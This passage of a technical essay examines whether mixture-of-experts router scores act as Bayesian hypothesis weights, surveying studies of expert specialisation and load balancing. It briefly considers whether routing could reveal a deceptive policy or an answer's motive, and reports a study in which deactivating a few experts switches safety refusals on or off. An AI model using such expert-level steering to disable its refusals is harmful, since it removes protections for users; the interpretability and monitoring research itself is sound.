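An updating test would start with two specific hypotheses, such as "court opinion" and "medical paper", and two experts whose scores might represent them. The researcher needs an independent measure of how probable each token is under each hypothesis, which separate language models trained on the two sources could provide, as in Branch-Train-Merge. If the two scores are hypothesis weights, each new token should change their log ratio by its log likelihood ratio:

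$$\log \frac{g_1(t)}{g_2(t)} - \log \frac{g_1(t-1)}{g_2(t-1)} = \log \frac{P_1(x_t \mid x_{<t})}{P_2(x_t \mid x_{<t})} .$$

For a softmax router, the left side is the change in the difference between the two logits, so the test works even when neither expert is selected. Plotting one side against the other should give a line with a slope of one. A slope of 0.3 would mean that the scores respond to the evidence, but much less than they should. The researcher could also check that tokens equally probable under both hypotheses leave the ratio unchanged, and that the ratio for identical sentences at the end of different documents reflects the earlier text.

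A researcher can run a martingale test without knowing what the hypotheses are. The researcher stops at some point in a text, records an expert's score, and samples many continuations from the model's own probabilities. If the score is 0.30 now, its average across the continuations should still be 0.30 after 50 tokens. Its squared changes, added up along each continuation, should average no more than 0.3 × 0.7, or 0.21. Suppose an expert mainly handles punctuation, with a score of 0.9 at commas and 0.1 on average elsewhere. Its expected score falls sharply at the word after a comma, so it fails the test. An expert whose score never changes passes the martingale test but fails the updating test as soon as relevant evidence appears.

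Existing work supports part of the objection. The small transformers in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* passed something close to an updating test, but they had no routers, so the result doesn't show that gate scores behave the same way.

A defender of the Bayesian reading could reply that a gate score mixes a hypothesis weight with information about the current token, so the tests should first remove the token's influence. This is reasonable, and a researcher could do it by averaging scores over many tokens or by subtracting each token's usual logits. But the result would be an estimate of something stored in the residual stream, rather than the score that selects and scales the experts. The router would be only one of many linear maps a researcher could use to try to recover that stored information.

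## What experts specialise in

In DEMix, each expert stands for a source of text because the researchers assigned it one. Experts are not assigned roles in ordinary training, so researchers have to work out afterwards whether any expert stands for something like a goal or a policy. So far they have found experts that specialise in punctuation, word endings, brackets and medical text, and they disagree about which kind of description fits best.

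### Tokens and syntax in the early studies

The first detailed studies suggested that experts specialise in types of words more than in subjects. *ST-MoE* (Zoph, Bello and colleagues, 2022) examined a model with an encoder that reads text and a decoder that writes it. Some encoder experts mainly received punctuation and others mainly articles or proper names, while the decoder's experts showed little specialisation. *OpenMoE* (Xue, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) found that a token's identity largely determined which experts received it, whatever the context. These assignments formed early in pre-training, the long initial phase of next-token training, and changed little afterwards.

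*Mixtral of Experts* (Jiang et al., 2024) compares Mixtral's routing on different parts of the Pile, a text collection that includes scientific papers, computer code and encyclopedia articles, and reports no obvious link between topic and expert. It also reports how often two consecutive tokens had the same top-ranked expert. The rate was about 14% in the first layer and roughly 25% in a middle layer, compared with 12.5% expected by chance with eight experts. At 25%, an expert stays on top for 1.33 tokens on average, compared with 1.14 by chance. An expert that embodied a policy for a whole conversation should stay on top for far longer.

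OpenMoE and Mixtral may not represent current models well. *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick, 2026) attributes the OpenMoE result to insufficient training. It also suggests that Mixtral's experts specialise little because of sparse upcycling, which starts all the experts as copies of one feed-forward network.

### Similar vectors take similar routes

Wang and colleagues explain specialisation by the fact that a standard router is a linear map. If two tokens have vectors $x$ and $x'$, their logits differ by the router matrix $W$ times $x - x'$. A small difference between the vectors can therefore produce only a small difference between the logits. Their Proposition 1 makes this more precise. Let $\Pi$ be the projection onto the $r$ directions that account for most of the token vectors' length. Then

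$$\|Wx - Wx'\| \;\le\; \|W\Pi\|\,\|\Pi(x-x')\| \;+\; \|W(I-\Pi)(x-x')\| .$$

$\|W\Pi\|$ is the largest factor by which the router can stretch a difference along those main directions. The last term covers the other directions and is small if the token vectors barely extend along them.

Tokens with very different vectors can get the same router scores, because most directions don't affect the router's logits. Suppose token vectors have two components, and the router's weight vectors for two experts are (2, 0) and (1, 0). The tokens (1, 0) and (1, 50) are far apart, but both get logits of 2 and 1 and scores of 0.731 and 0.269. A real router with 128 experts and vectors of 2,048 numbers has at least 1,920 independent directions that don't affect its logits.

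The researchers compared pairs of tokens from 16 web texts in the middle layer of each of five models. Tokens with similar vectors always had similar logits, but tokens with very different vectors sometimes did too. The paper's abstract calls vector similarity both necessary and sufficient for similar expert use, but these results support only sufficiency.

Even sufficiency is less certain for the lower-ranked experts, because a tiny change in logits can alter which expert the router selects. In another test, keeping only the 1,200 main directions out of 2,048 usually left the top-ranked expert the same but changed the sixth-ranked expert for more than 40% of tokens.

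Unrelated prompts can share nearly all their experts in some layers. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b runs four of 32 experts per layer. In its later layers, it used almost the same experts when reading a difficult exam question as when reading a passage on the history of Wimbledon. Expert use diverged once the model began to answer the question.

To test how general this was, the researchers kept only 12 experts in each of the last two layers, chosen by their use on a single paragraph. The model's prediction loss rose by less than 10% on prompts about four topics, but rose substantially on answers. The researchers suspect that gpt-oss-20b's vectors converge at the end of a prompt because the model opens its answers in much the same way. Vectors did not converge comparably in a Baidu model without this kind of structured reasoning. In gpt-oss-20b, at least, someone who read the late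 routers' choices during the prompt would learn very little about what the model would write.

The geometric result nearly restates what a linear map does, and it is compatible with the idea that routing follows topic. If medical texts produce similar vectors along directions that affect the router's output, routing will follow both geometry and topic. The result does imply that an expert can stand for a policy only if the token vectors in the residual stream already separate text produced under that policy from other text.

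### How far token identity goes

*RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) measured how well simple information predicts which experts a token will use. One predictor used only the token, a second also used the previous token, and a third used a sparse autoencoder. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites a model's internal vector as a combination of a few features from a list of many thousands. The features often have a recognisable meaning, such as "names of diseases". The table gives the results for five layers of gpt-oss-20b as F1 scores, which combine the share of predictions that are right with the share of actual cases that the predictor finds. A perfect predictor scores 1.

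| Predictor | Layer 4 | Layer 8 | Layer 12 | Layer 16 | Layer 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current token | 0.472 | 0.442 | 0.296 | 0.343 | 0.369 |
| Current and previous token | 0.535 | 0.511 | 0.356 | 0.406 | 0.411 |
| Autoencoder features | 0.569 | 0.702 | 0.730 | 0.439 | 0.789 |

Token identity predicts routing best in the early layers. In layer 12, features of the residual stream predict routing more than twice as well as token identity does. The dip in layer 16 is probably due to the autoencoder, which reconstructs that layer's vectors poorly. In OLMoE, by contrast, the token alone scored 0.564 in layer 11 and the features scored 0.740, so the token accounts for much more of the routing there. How closely experts follow tokens therefore depends on the model and the layer.

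Wang and colleagues found the same change with depth in a small example. They placed the word "apple" in an everyday text and in a text about programming. In the first layer of gpt-oss-20b, the two occurrences used largely the same experts, but the overlap shrank in later layers. They found the same pattern for a six-token sentence placed in everyday and medical settings.

### Many unrelated features in one expert

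If context matters, an expert might specialise in a broad subject such as medicine. Lasy and colleagues contrast this with superposed specialisation, their term for one expert handling many narrow, largely unrelated features. Text contains far more kinds of content than a layer has experts, so each expert has to handle several. The two views differ on whether the kinds that share an expert are related.

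For each expert, the researchers found the 20 features that best predicted its use. A language model described each feature, and the researchers grouped the descriptions into about 50 clusters by meaning. If each expert handled a single subject, its 20 features should all fall into one cluster. On average, they fell into 11.3 clusters in layer 20 of gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in layer 15 of OLMoE. One expert was used for both C preprocessor directives and spices and herbs, and another for both medical conditions and electronic components.

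Random assignment to 50 clusters of equal size would give an average of $50\,(1 - 0.98^{20})$, or about 16.6 clusters. Experts are more coherent than that, though nearer to random than to a single cluster. But a broad subject like medicine could easily cover several of the 50 clusters, so a prediction of exactly one is strict. Clusters of unequal size would also lower the random figure, which would make the experts look less coherent by comparison.

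Lasy and colleagues offer a plausible reason for this arrangement. Two features that rarely occur together can share an expert without interfering with each other. Diseases and their treatments often appear in the same sentence, so an expert that handled both would have to process them at the same time. Lasy and colleagues also suggest that load balancing contributes.

Superposed specialisation makes it hard to read hypothesis weights from gate scores. If expert 4 in the four-expert example handled both spices and preprocessor directives, a score of 0.3 could mean that the text resembled either. Even if expert 4 also handled a deceptive policy, its score would still rise for recipes.

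### Experts as narrow operators

Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) are more optimistic about labels. In *The Expert Strikes Back*, they argue that experts perform specific tasks, such as closing brackets in LaTeX. For each of several hundred experts, they collected the 20 passages where the expert's gate score multiplied by the length of its output vector was highest. A language model then wrote a one-sentence label based on these passages and the words the expert promoted.

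The labels are often very narrow. In OLMoE, an expert in layer 1 responds to chemical endings such as "-amine" and promotes word fragments that continue them. One in layer 4 handles patents and legal citations, one in layer 15 closes LaTeX brackets, and another completes the rules of role-playing games. An expert in layer 44 of Qwen3-30B responds to text on the administrative geography of Iran that moves from province to county to district.

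A second language model tested the labels by judging whether each one fitted ten passages in which the expert was active and ten in which other experts were. Most labels had F1 scores above 0.8. Lasy and colleagues tested the same labelling method under harder conditions, with 15 positive and 85 negative examples and a stricter definition of a match. The method's average score was 0.383 on gpt-oss-20b and 0.305 on OLMoE. Their own labels, which combine 45 features per expert, scored 0.492 and 0.602.

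Much of the gap comes from what the tests measure. Answering "active" every time scores 0.67 when half the examples are positive, but 0.26 when 15% are. Herbst and colleagues also drew their positive examples from cases where an expert had its greatest effect, while Lasy and colleagues drew theirs from all the text that used the expert. An expert can close brackets when its output is largest and do many other things the rest of the time. A gate score covers all of these uses, so Lasy and colleagues' test is more relevant to what the score means.

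Herbst and colleagues also tested whether experts influence the words that their labels predict. For example, in "We need to address the elephant in the room", an expert labelled for common idioms should be active at the second "the" and promote "room". They wrote 20 such cases for each of 30 OLMoE experts. In most cases, the expert was among the top eight contributors to the target word in its layer. On sentences written for other experts, it was inactive 80% of the time.

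The second figure is weaker evidence than it seems. OLMoE runs eight of 64 experts for each token, so the average expert is inactive for 87.5% of tokens. Ranking among the top eight contributors also means little more than being selected and having a positive effect. The cases where the expert ranked first are better evidence that the labels describe real specialisation.

The argument that late experts are task specialists rather than subject specialists has a similar problem. The researchers divided the vocabulary into between 10 and 5,000 clusters and measured how far the words promoted by each expert differed from the layer's average. They found a much larger difference with 5,000 clusters than with 10. But merging clusters can never increase this kind of difference, so finer clusters would tend to give a higher number for subject specialists too. The individual examples are better evidence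 that the experts specialise in narrow tasks.

### Domain neurons inside mixed experts

Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, studied single neurons within experts, the individual components of an expert's hidden layer. They ranked neurons by the size of their contributions to the residual stream, including the gate score. Their texts covered chat, mathematics, medicine, Chinese and code. All except code came in two formats, free generation and multiple choice, which made nine groups. They split each group in half and selected the top 6.25% of neurons in each layer for each half.

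Across six models, two halves of the same group shared 58–74% of their selected neurons, while different groups shared 15–24%. Two random selections would share about 6%. The selected neurons therefore depend strongly on the kind of text.

This could happen simply because medical texts contain medical words. To check, the researchers repeated the measurement using only tokens that appeared in all groups. The table gives the percentage overlaps for four of the models.

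| Model | Same group, all tokens | Different groups, all tokens | Same group, shared tokens | Different groups, shared tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 66.1 | 16.3 | 71.7 | 28.8 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 69.7 | 18.7 | 75.0 | 33.0 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 57.8 | 15.2 | 73.6 | 36.3 |
| OLMoE | 74.3 | 23.7 | 85.7 | 48.2 |

Different groups share more neurons when they share tokens, so token identity matters. But 74% to 91% of the original gap remains across the six models, which means the same tokens use different neurons in different kinds of text. The test is narrow because only 6 to 11 distinct tokens appeared in every group, but it is good evidence that routing and expert computation don't depend on tokens alone.

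For each group of texts, Zhou and colleagues then identified the experts that held an unusually large share of the neurons selected for that group alone. In Qwen3-30B, about 16% of experts qualified for a typical group, and they held 83% of those neurons. They also received 40% of the expert selections on new text from that group, compared with 14% on text from other groups. In Qwen1.5-MoE, the difference was much smaller, 27% against 23%.

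The same experts usually also hold neurons for other groups, so an expert can be used more for one domain without being exclusive to it. This helps reconcile the conflicting studies. When Lasy and colleagues repeated the Mixtral analysis on gpt-oss-20b, most experts received text from each part of the Pile roughly in proportion to its size, although a few received a much larger share of code or scientific papers. *The Illusion of Specialization* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) likewise describes a "standing committee" of experts that handles much of the processing in every domain.

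An observer can therefore use routing as evidence about domain. In Qwen3-30B, one selection of a domain's favoured experts multiplies the odds on that domain, relative to a typical other domain, by 40/14, or nearly three. In Qwen1.5-MoE, the factor is less than 1.2. Many selections could make the observer confident, though selections for nearby tokens are not independent. The observer would compute the resulting posterior, using the model's routing choices as data.

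Text format matters as well as domain. Generated and multiple-choice texts on the same subject shared 35% of their selected neurons on average, compared with 61–67% for two samples in the same format, so an expert or neuron that seems to specialise in medicine may partly specialise in medical exam questions.

### Interventions on experts and neurons

Several experiments suggest that experts' domain preferences affect the model's answers and are not just a by-product of routing. In *What Gets Activated*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) identified experts with domain preferences and others with a strong causal effect on the output, and improved performance by adjusting the weights of both kinds. In *Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts*, Bandarkar, Yang and colleagues (2026) raised the router scores of experts often used for English text, which improved results in other languages.

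Zhou and colleagues tested the opposite change by setting a domain's top 10% of neurons to zero. On WinoGrande, a test of everyday reasoning with two options per question, Qwen3-30B fell from 70.3% to 51.4% when they removed the neurons selected using generated chat text. Removing the same number of neurons that were least important across all domains gave a score of 71.6%. The model relies on the first set of neurons, but that set includes neurons that other domains also use, so the fall to near chance doesn't show that the removed neurons are exclusively for chat.

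The intervention closest to a behavioural policy is in *Steering MoE LLMs via Expert (De)Activation*, where Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2026) report that deactivating a small set of experts can switch safety refusals on or off. Lasy and colleagues point out that such results show that an expert takes part in a behaviour, not that it does nothing else. For instance, an expert that often handles Spanish may mostly process other text. Changing its weight can alter the model's Spanish even if the weight doesn't measure how likely the text is to be Spanish.

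### EMO: experts that follow the document

Specialisation by subject becomes much clearer when training encourages it. *EMO*, from the University of California, Berkeley, and the Allen Institute for AI, makes all the tokens in a document choose their experts from a shared pool, because tokens in the same document usually concern the same subject. Unlike DEMix, EMO needs no subject labels, because it uses only document boundaries.

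In training, the router first computes softmax scores for all the tokens in a document. It averages each expert's scores over the document and puts the $d$ experts with the highest averages in the pool:

$$\mathcal{D} = \text{top-}d \text{ of } \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} p_t .$$

Here $p_t$ is the list of scores for token $t$, and $T$ is the number of tokens. The router then sets the scores of experts outside the pool to zero, rescales the others to add up to one, and picks each token's top eight experts. Each document gets a random pool size between eight and 127. With a fixed pool of 32, a smaller trial model did well when it ran with 32 experts but worse when it ran with all of them. Random pool sizes removed this problem.

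EMO has 14 billion parameters and uses one billion of them per token. Each layer has 127 routed experts and one shared expert. The researchers trained EMO and a standard model with the same architecture on the same trillion tokens. With all experts available, EMO scored 42.8 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects, and the standard model scored 42.4. EMO scored slightly lower on the other four sets of tests, including 12.0 against 13.9 on school mathematics problems. The constraint seems to reduce performance slightly, although the researchers describe the two models as matched.

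The difference between EMO and the standard model appears when most of the experts are removed. For each subject, the researchers ranked experts by their average score on a few example questions and kept only the top ones in each layer. With 25% of its experts, EMO lost about one percentage point, while the standard model lost about ten. With 12.5%, EMO lost about three points and the standard model about 15. A single example question that included worked demonstrations was enough to choose a good set of experts.

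The researchers also took a standard model and added the document constraint only for a final 50 billion tokens. The table gives MMLU scores for both versions.

| Experts kept per layer | EMO | Constraint added at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 42.8 | 42.3 |
| 64 | 42.5 | 41.3 |
| 32 | 41.4 | 38.8 |
| 16 | 39.9 | 35.4 |
| 8 | 36.1 | 32.1 |

The late change produced some of the same structure, but training with the constraint from the start worked better.

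EMO's routing patterns also look different. The researchers took the first 100 tokens of 12,000 documents and grouped the tokens by their router scores. In the standard model, the groups had descriptions such as "prepositions", "proper names" and "definite articles", much as in the early studies. EMO's groups included health, news reporting, film and music reviews, and US politics, and most tokens in a document fell into the same group. The researchers also compared average routing between pairs of subjects, across 24 subject areas, on a scale where 1 means identical proportions. Most pairs scored above 0.6 in the standard model and below 0.4 in EMO. The separation was clearest in later layers.

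In a smaller training run, reduced versions of EMO did worse on MMLU's catch-all category, "other", than models of the same reduced size trained from scratch. This category mixes unrelated topics, so the result supports the claim that the experts have become subject specialists. The researchers left the category out of their averages because it isn't a specific subject. This is reasonable for their purpose, but it means that the reported average drops in performance apply only when the user knows the subject in advance.

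A hypothesis about a whole text has to persist across it, and EMO comes closer to this than a standard model because its experts tend to stay in use throughout a document. But the pool of permitted experts depends on an average of scores, which doesn't accumulate evidence as a hypothesis weight does. An expert that scores 0.55 against a rival's 0.45 on each of 100 tokens still averages 0.55. The average also covers the whole document, so the experts permitted for a token can depend on later text.

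### From a domain to a policy

Experts in current models specialise partly by topic, not only by token. The same word can go to different experts depending on context, neuron activity differs by domain even on identical tokens, and a modest change in training can make whole groups of experts specialise in a subject. But a subject is different from a policy. A policy determines what a model does across many subjects, and two policies can treat the same subject differently.

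To find an expert for a policy, researchers would need texts that match in subject, format and vocabulary but differ in the aim behind them. Most of the studies vary the subject, language or format instead. Wang and colleagues came closest to this comparison. They ran three mixture-of-experts models on solutions that 60 models had written to 30 competition mathematics problems. For each solution, they identified the smallest set of experts that received 80% of the expert assignments. Solutions to the same problem written by different models shared only about 60% of these experts, about the same as solutions to different problems written by one model. Solutions to the same problem written by the same model shared considerably more.

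Routing therefore reflects something about who wrote a text, at least as strongly as which problem the text solves. This is the most encouraging result for anyone hoping to find policies in the router, because an author's disposition could be one cause of this pattern. But the solutions also differ in wording, layout and length, and the geometric account predicts that these differences alone would change the routing.

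The timing of specialisation is another reason for doubt. Developers shape much of an assistant's conduct in post-training, when a model learns from example answers and from judgments about which answers are better. Zhou and colleagues found that the importance of individual neurons changed greatly during pre-training, while the ranking of whole experts stayed fairly stable. In OLMoE, the correlation between neuron rankings at the first and last pre-training checkpoints was only 0.337. The first round of training on example answers changed the rankings further, but they barely changed after that, with correlations above 0.99 between successive versions.

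Later post-training thus appears to leave the specialisation of neurons and experts mostly unchanged. These measurements used ordinary text on the chosen subjects, so they could miss a change that appears only in rare situations, but they make it unlikely that the later stages turn domain experts into general-purpose policies. An honest and a dishonest answer to the same medical question would probably both use the experts favoured by medical text, so high scores for those experts would identify the subject but not the motive.

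## What load balancing does to the scores

Even if an expert represented one clear hypothesis, its scores could be wrong as probabilities. The fifth condition was that a score of 0.032 should behave like a probability of about 3%, and should still do so after load balancing. Developers balance the load across experts to use their hardware and parameters well. Some balancing methods change the scores, and others change which experts run.

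### Why routers collapse

Next-token training tends to concentrate tokens on a few experts. *Input Domain Aware MoE* (Hua, Cao and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to the router's training signal, which scales with each expert's gate score. If two experts have scores of 0.6 and 0.1 and both help equally, the logit of the first rises six times as fast, while experts outside the top k usually get no signal. An expert with a small early lead therefore receives more tokens, improves faster and then receives still more.

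In *Rethinking MoE Load Balancing as Feedback Control*, Hou and Yurtsever (2026) trained models with 64 experts per layer, eight of them running for each token, first on seven kinds of text and then on computer code alone. Without balancing, the busiest expert in a layer ended up with about 89% of the tokens on average, compared with 12.5% under an even split. Nearly a quarter of the experts received almost none.

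In these short runs, perplexity was only slightly worse without balancing, at 3.23, compared with 3.21 to 3.22 with balancing. But the idle experts waste memory, and large models spread their experts over many processors, so the other processors have to wait for the one with the busiest expert.

Removing load balancing wouldn't turn the scores into degrees of belief, because the router could collapse. An expert's average score could then be close to zero because the expert started badly and never recovered, even if it might have suited a large share of the text.

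### The auxiliary loss

The usual remedy is an auxiliary loss, a penalty for uneven use that developers add to the next-token loss. *Switch Transformers* (2021), which describes a model that runs one expert per token, gives the standard form:

$$\text{balancing loss} = \alpha\, N \sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i\, P_i .$$

Here $N$ is the number of experts, $f_i$ is the fraction of tokens in the batch that go to expert $i$, and $P_i$ is that expert's average softmax score over the same batch. The constant $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. *Switch Transformers* uses 0.01, after a search from 0.1 down to 0.00001.

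Only $P_i$ carries a gradient. The fraction $f_i$ comes from counting tokens, so it stays the same under a small change in the logits and jumps when a token changes expert. Training therefore cannot adjust $f_i$ directly. Instead, $f_i$ sets how strongly the loss penalizes the average score $P_i$. Training lowers the scores of busy experts and raises those of idle ones until enough tokens switch.

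Hou and Yurtsever work out the effect on a single token. Let $\rho_i$ be the load on expert $i$ divided by its fair share, so that $\rho_i = 1.6$ means 60% too many tokens. In a batch of $T$ tokens, the balancing signal to the logit $z_i$ of one token is

$$-\frac{\alpha}{T}\; g_i \Big( \rho_i - \sum_j g_j\, \rho_j \Big),$$

where $g_i$ is the softmax score before selection. This has the same shape as the classical and modern signals, a gate score times a comparison with an average, but it compares traffic. Nothing in it depends on how well an expert predicts.

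The four-expert token has scores of 0.644, 0.237, 0.087 and 0.032. If the experts' relative loads are 1.6, 1.2, 0.8 and 0.4, the average load, weighted by the token's scores, is 1.397. Without the factor $\alpha/T$, the signals are −0.131, +0.047, +0.052 and +0.032. Expert 4's score goes up because few other tokens were routed to it, even though it didn't run on this token.

Training settles where the balancing signal and the next-token signal cancel. If prediction persistently favours uneven use of the experts, some imbalance remains. Hou and Yurtsever show that this imbalance shrinks in proportion to $1/\alpha$ but does not disappear. The final scores therefore depend on $\alpha$ as well as on the text. Two developers could train the same network on the same data with different values of $\alpha$ and get different scores for the same token.

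### The calibration identity

Posterior probabilities have to satisfy a simple accounting rule. Averaged over all the data, the posterior probability of a component must equal that component's share of the data:

$$\sum_x P(x)\, P(c \mid x) = P(c) .$$

If 20% of the tokens in a corpus are poetry, a calibrated observer's probability of poetry must average 0.20 over the corpus, however well the observer can recognise poetry. An observer who always recognises it would give a probability of one to a fifth of the tokens and zero to the rest, while one who can't tell at all would give every token 0.20.

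Load balancing sets the same average to a different value. *$\phi$-Balancing for Mixture-of-Experts Training* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines the goal as a uniform average of the router's scores over the whole training corpus. With $N$ experts, each expert's score should then average $1/N$, whatever the corpus contains.

Suppose a layer has two experts, one for code and one for poetry, and the corpus is 80% code and 20% poetry. An equal split gives each expert 50 of every 100 tokens. Only 20 of those 100 are poetry, so the poetry expert also receives 30 code tokens. The table shows the calibrated scores and two ways of raising the poetry expert's average score to 0.50.

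| Router | Poetry expert's score on code | Score on poetry | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated | 0 | 1 | 0.20 |
| Balanced, confident | 1 on 30 of 80 tokens, 0 on the other 50 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Balanced, spread out | 0.375 on all 80 tokens | 1 | 0.50 |

In the second row, only 20 of the 50 tokens with a score of one are poetry, so a score of one corresponds to a probability of 40%. In the third row, a score of 0.375 corresponds to a probability of zero. The router in the third row gives the experts equal average scores, but top-1 routing would still send all the code to the code expert, so the auxiliary loss would keep changing the router's scores.

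Trained routers probably fall between the two. Hua and colleagues argue that the loss pushes tokens across the boundary between experts and leaves many of them close to it, with nearly even scores. In the example, those would be code tokens with a poetry score of around 0.5. Their scores would come from the need to fill the poetry expert's quota, though an observer might mistake them for uncertainty about the text.

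### Equal clusters as a defence

A good reply to this argument is that nobody defined expert 2 as the poetry expert. If the clusters have no fixed meaning, balancing merely chooses clusters of equal size. Expert 2's cluster might be "poetry and code comments", which makes up half of the corpus, so an average score of 0.50 would be exactly right. As with the kitchen rota, Bayes' rule holds because the scores define the clusters.

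Hua and colleagues built a router along these lines for models that process images and text. It fits a mixture of Gaussian clusters to the token vectors and routes by the posterior over clusters, independently of the next-token loss. Each expert handles several clusters, and the cluster priors control the load. Suppose such a router divided the 80:20 corpus into ten equal clusters, eight of code and two of poetry. One expert could take five code clusters, and the other the remaining three code clusters and both poetry clusters. The load would be even, and the posterior over clusters could still be calibrated. An expert's score would be the probability that the token belongs to any of its clusters, even if those clusters have nothing in common. Lasy and colleagues suspected that load balancing contributes to this kind of mixed specialisation.

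The reply fails once an expert is meant to represent a given hypothesis. The corpus then determines the share of poetry, so a developer can't choose it to suit the hardware. The mismatch is worst for rare hypotheses. If a hypothesis is true of one token in 1,000, its posterior must average 0.001. In a balanced layer with 64 experts, every expert's score averages about 0.0156, almost 16 times as high as it should be. Even if the expert's score were one for every token for which the hypothesis was true, those tokens would supply only 6.4% of its total score.

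Replacing the true prior with an equal one, which anyone could correct afterwards, would not be enough to split the tokens equally. Suppose a typical code token is 1,000 times as probable under the code hypothesis as under the poetry hypothesis. With the true prior, the posterior probability of poetry is one in 4,001. With equal priors it is one in 1,001, and the code expert still gets all the code. To make the two hypotheses equally probable for such a token, the prior would have to favour poetry by 1,000 to one. Balancing therefore has to distort the prior more when the hypotheses are more distinct.

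How much distortion a given $\alpha$ produces depends on what opposes it. In the original mixture of experts, with complete predictors and a bias term in the gate, adding the auxiliary loss changes the condition for convergence to

$$\overline{h_i} = \overline{g_i} + \alpha\; \overline{g_i \Big(\rho_i - \sum_j g_j\, \rho_j\Big)} ,$$

where the bars are averages over the training data and $h_i$ is the responsibility. Suppose the gate gives the right expert a score of 0.9 on both code and poetry. The relative loads are 1.6 and 0.4, and with $\alpha = 0.01$ the code expert's average responsibility exceeds its average score by only 0.001. So weak a penalty would barely disturb experts that already made very different predictions, and it would not equalise their traffic either. A transformer layer is easier to move, because swapping one expert for another often changes the prediction very little.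 In Hou and Yurtsever's models, the same $\alpha$ cut the busiest expert's share from 89% to 31%.

### Selecting by one number and weighting by another

The second main approach balances load without adding a term to the training loss. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts*, give each expert a bias $b_i$, add it to the expert's score, and select the k experts with the highest sums. After each batch, they raise the bias of every underused expert by a small fixed step, usually 0.001, and lower that of every overused one by the same amount. The bias affects only which experts are selected, and the weight on a selected expert's output still comes from the score without the bias. Kimi K3's correction to its sigmoid scores works the same way.

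For the four-expert token, suppose the biases have reached the values below. The last row rescales the scores of the two selected experts.

| | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 | Expert 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.644 | 0.237 | 0.087 | 0.032 |
| Bias | −0.10 | −0.08 | +0.10 | +0.08 |
| Score plus bias | 0.544 | 0.157 | 0.187 | 0.112 |
| Weight on output | 0.881 | 0 | 0.119 | 0 |

Expert 2 has nearly three times the unbiased score of expert 3, but expert 3 runs and expert 2 doesn't. Either of two scores could therefore be called an expert's "probability". The biased score determines which experts run, and the unbiased score determines how much each of them contributes.

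The biased score is a weaker candidate for a posterior weight than the unbiased score. It can be negative or greater than one, and the bias is added to the score, whereas a change of prior would multiply it. Wang, Gao and colleagues also tried a multiplicative bias, which ranks the experts as a changed prior would. Its perplexity was 9.52 to 9.54, compared with 9.50 for the additive bias. They kept the additive bias for reasons unrelated to Bayes' rule.

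The unbiased score is a better candidate for a posterior weight because no balancing gradient acts on it. A defender of the Bayesian reading could reasonably say that these models keep belief separate from load balancing. The separation is incomplete, though, because each expert learns only from the tokens that the biased selection sends it, and the router then learns from how those experts perform.

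The bias balances load very well. In a model with one billion parameters, the busiest expert exceeded its fair share by 72% with the auxiliary loss and by 4% with the bias. Perplexity was 9.56 with the auxiliary loss and 9.50 with the bias, but the bias's effect on quality varies between studies. *Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training* (Teng, Li and Wen, 2026) reports that a model with 10.3 billion parameters had an average benchmark score of 0.643 with the bias and 0.663 with the auxiliary loss.

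### Noise, capacity limits and the z-loss

Some routers add random noise to the logits so that less favoured experts sometimes run. Teng and colleagues give a version with Gumbel noise, which is $-\ln(-\ln u)$ for a random number $u$ between zero and one. With this noise, when only the top expert runs, each expert's chance of being selected exactly equals its softmax score, so expert 4 would run 3.2% of the time. The score is then a true probability, but it describes a random draw that the developer added rather than a belief about the text.

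A capacity limit caps the number of tokens an expert can process in a batch. In *Switch Transformers*, the cap is an equal share of the batch's tokens times a constant such as 1.25. With 1,000 tokens and ten experts, that constant lets each expert take at most 125 tokens, and any further tokens skip the layer. This typically affected fewer than 1% of tokens. Their scores have no effect on the output because other tokens in the batch have already filled the expert.

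The router z-loss, which *ST-MoE* introduced to make training more stable, penalises large logits. *OLMoE* (2024), the paper on the open model of that name, gives the formula, which is an average over tokens of

$$\Big( \log \sum_j e^{z_j} \Big)^2 ,$$

with a usual weight of 0.001. For logits of 2, 1, 0 and −1, the logarithm is 2.44 and its square is 5.95. Subtracting 2.44 from every logit would remove the penalty without changing any score. But the gradient lowers each logit in proportion to its score, so the top expert's logit falls fastest and the scores become more even, at least at first.

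The z-loss also affects the priors implied by the Gaussian reading, because it depends on the overall level of the logits and can therefore move the average router vector. In a model trained with the z-loss, priors derived from the router's weights partly reflect a penalty meant to prevent numerical overflow.

### Balancing each document or the whole corpus

The calibration identity concerns averages over a corpus, but many developers have balanced expert use over much smaller sets of text. Large training runs split each batch into micro-batches, one per processor, and standard software computes the auxiliary loss on each micro-batch separately before averaging. *Demons in the Detail* (Qiu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) points out that a micro-batch often holds only a few sequences, frequently from one domain. The loss then pushes the router to spread a page of code over all the experts.

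This severely constrains any expert that stands for a hypothesis about a whole text. Suppose a layer has 64 experts, one runs per token, and the router gives all of a document's weight to a single expert. If the balancing loss covers only that document, it equals $64\alpha$, compared with $\alpha$ for an even spread. With $\alpha = 0.01$, the difference is 0.63, which adds as much to the training loss as raising perplexity by almost 90%. If the balancing loss covers a large batch in which other documents use the other experts equally, the same routing does not raise it above $\alpha$. A design like EMO, which confines each document to a pool of experts, needs balancing over a large batch.

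Chen and colleagues describe the problem as a statistical bias. Suppose one batch is all code and goes entirely to expert 1, and the next is all poetry and goes entirely to expert 2. The average over both batches is perfectly balanced, but each batch incurs the full penalty. The average penalty over small batches therefore differs from the penalty computed on their average. Their method bases the penalty on a running average of the scores across batches.

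Qiu and colleagues took the simpler approach of sharing the expert counts among processors so that the loss covers the whole batch. They trained a model with 3.4 billion parameters on 120 billion tokens. Perplexity was 8.167 when the loss covered four sequences at a time and 8.038 when it covered 512. Larger models also improved.

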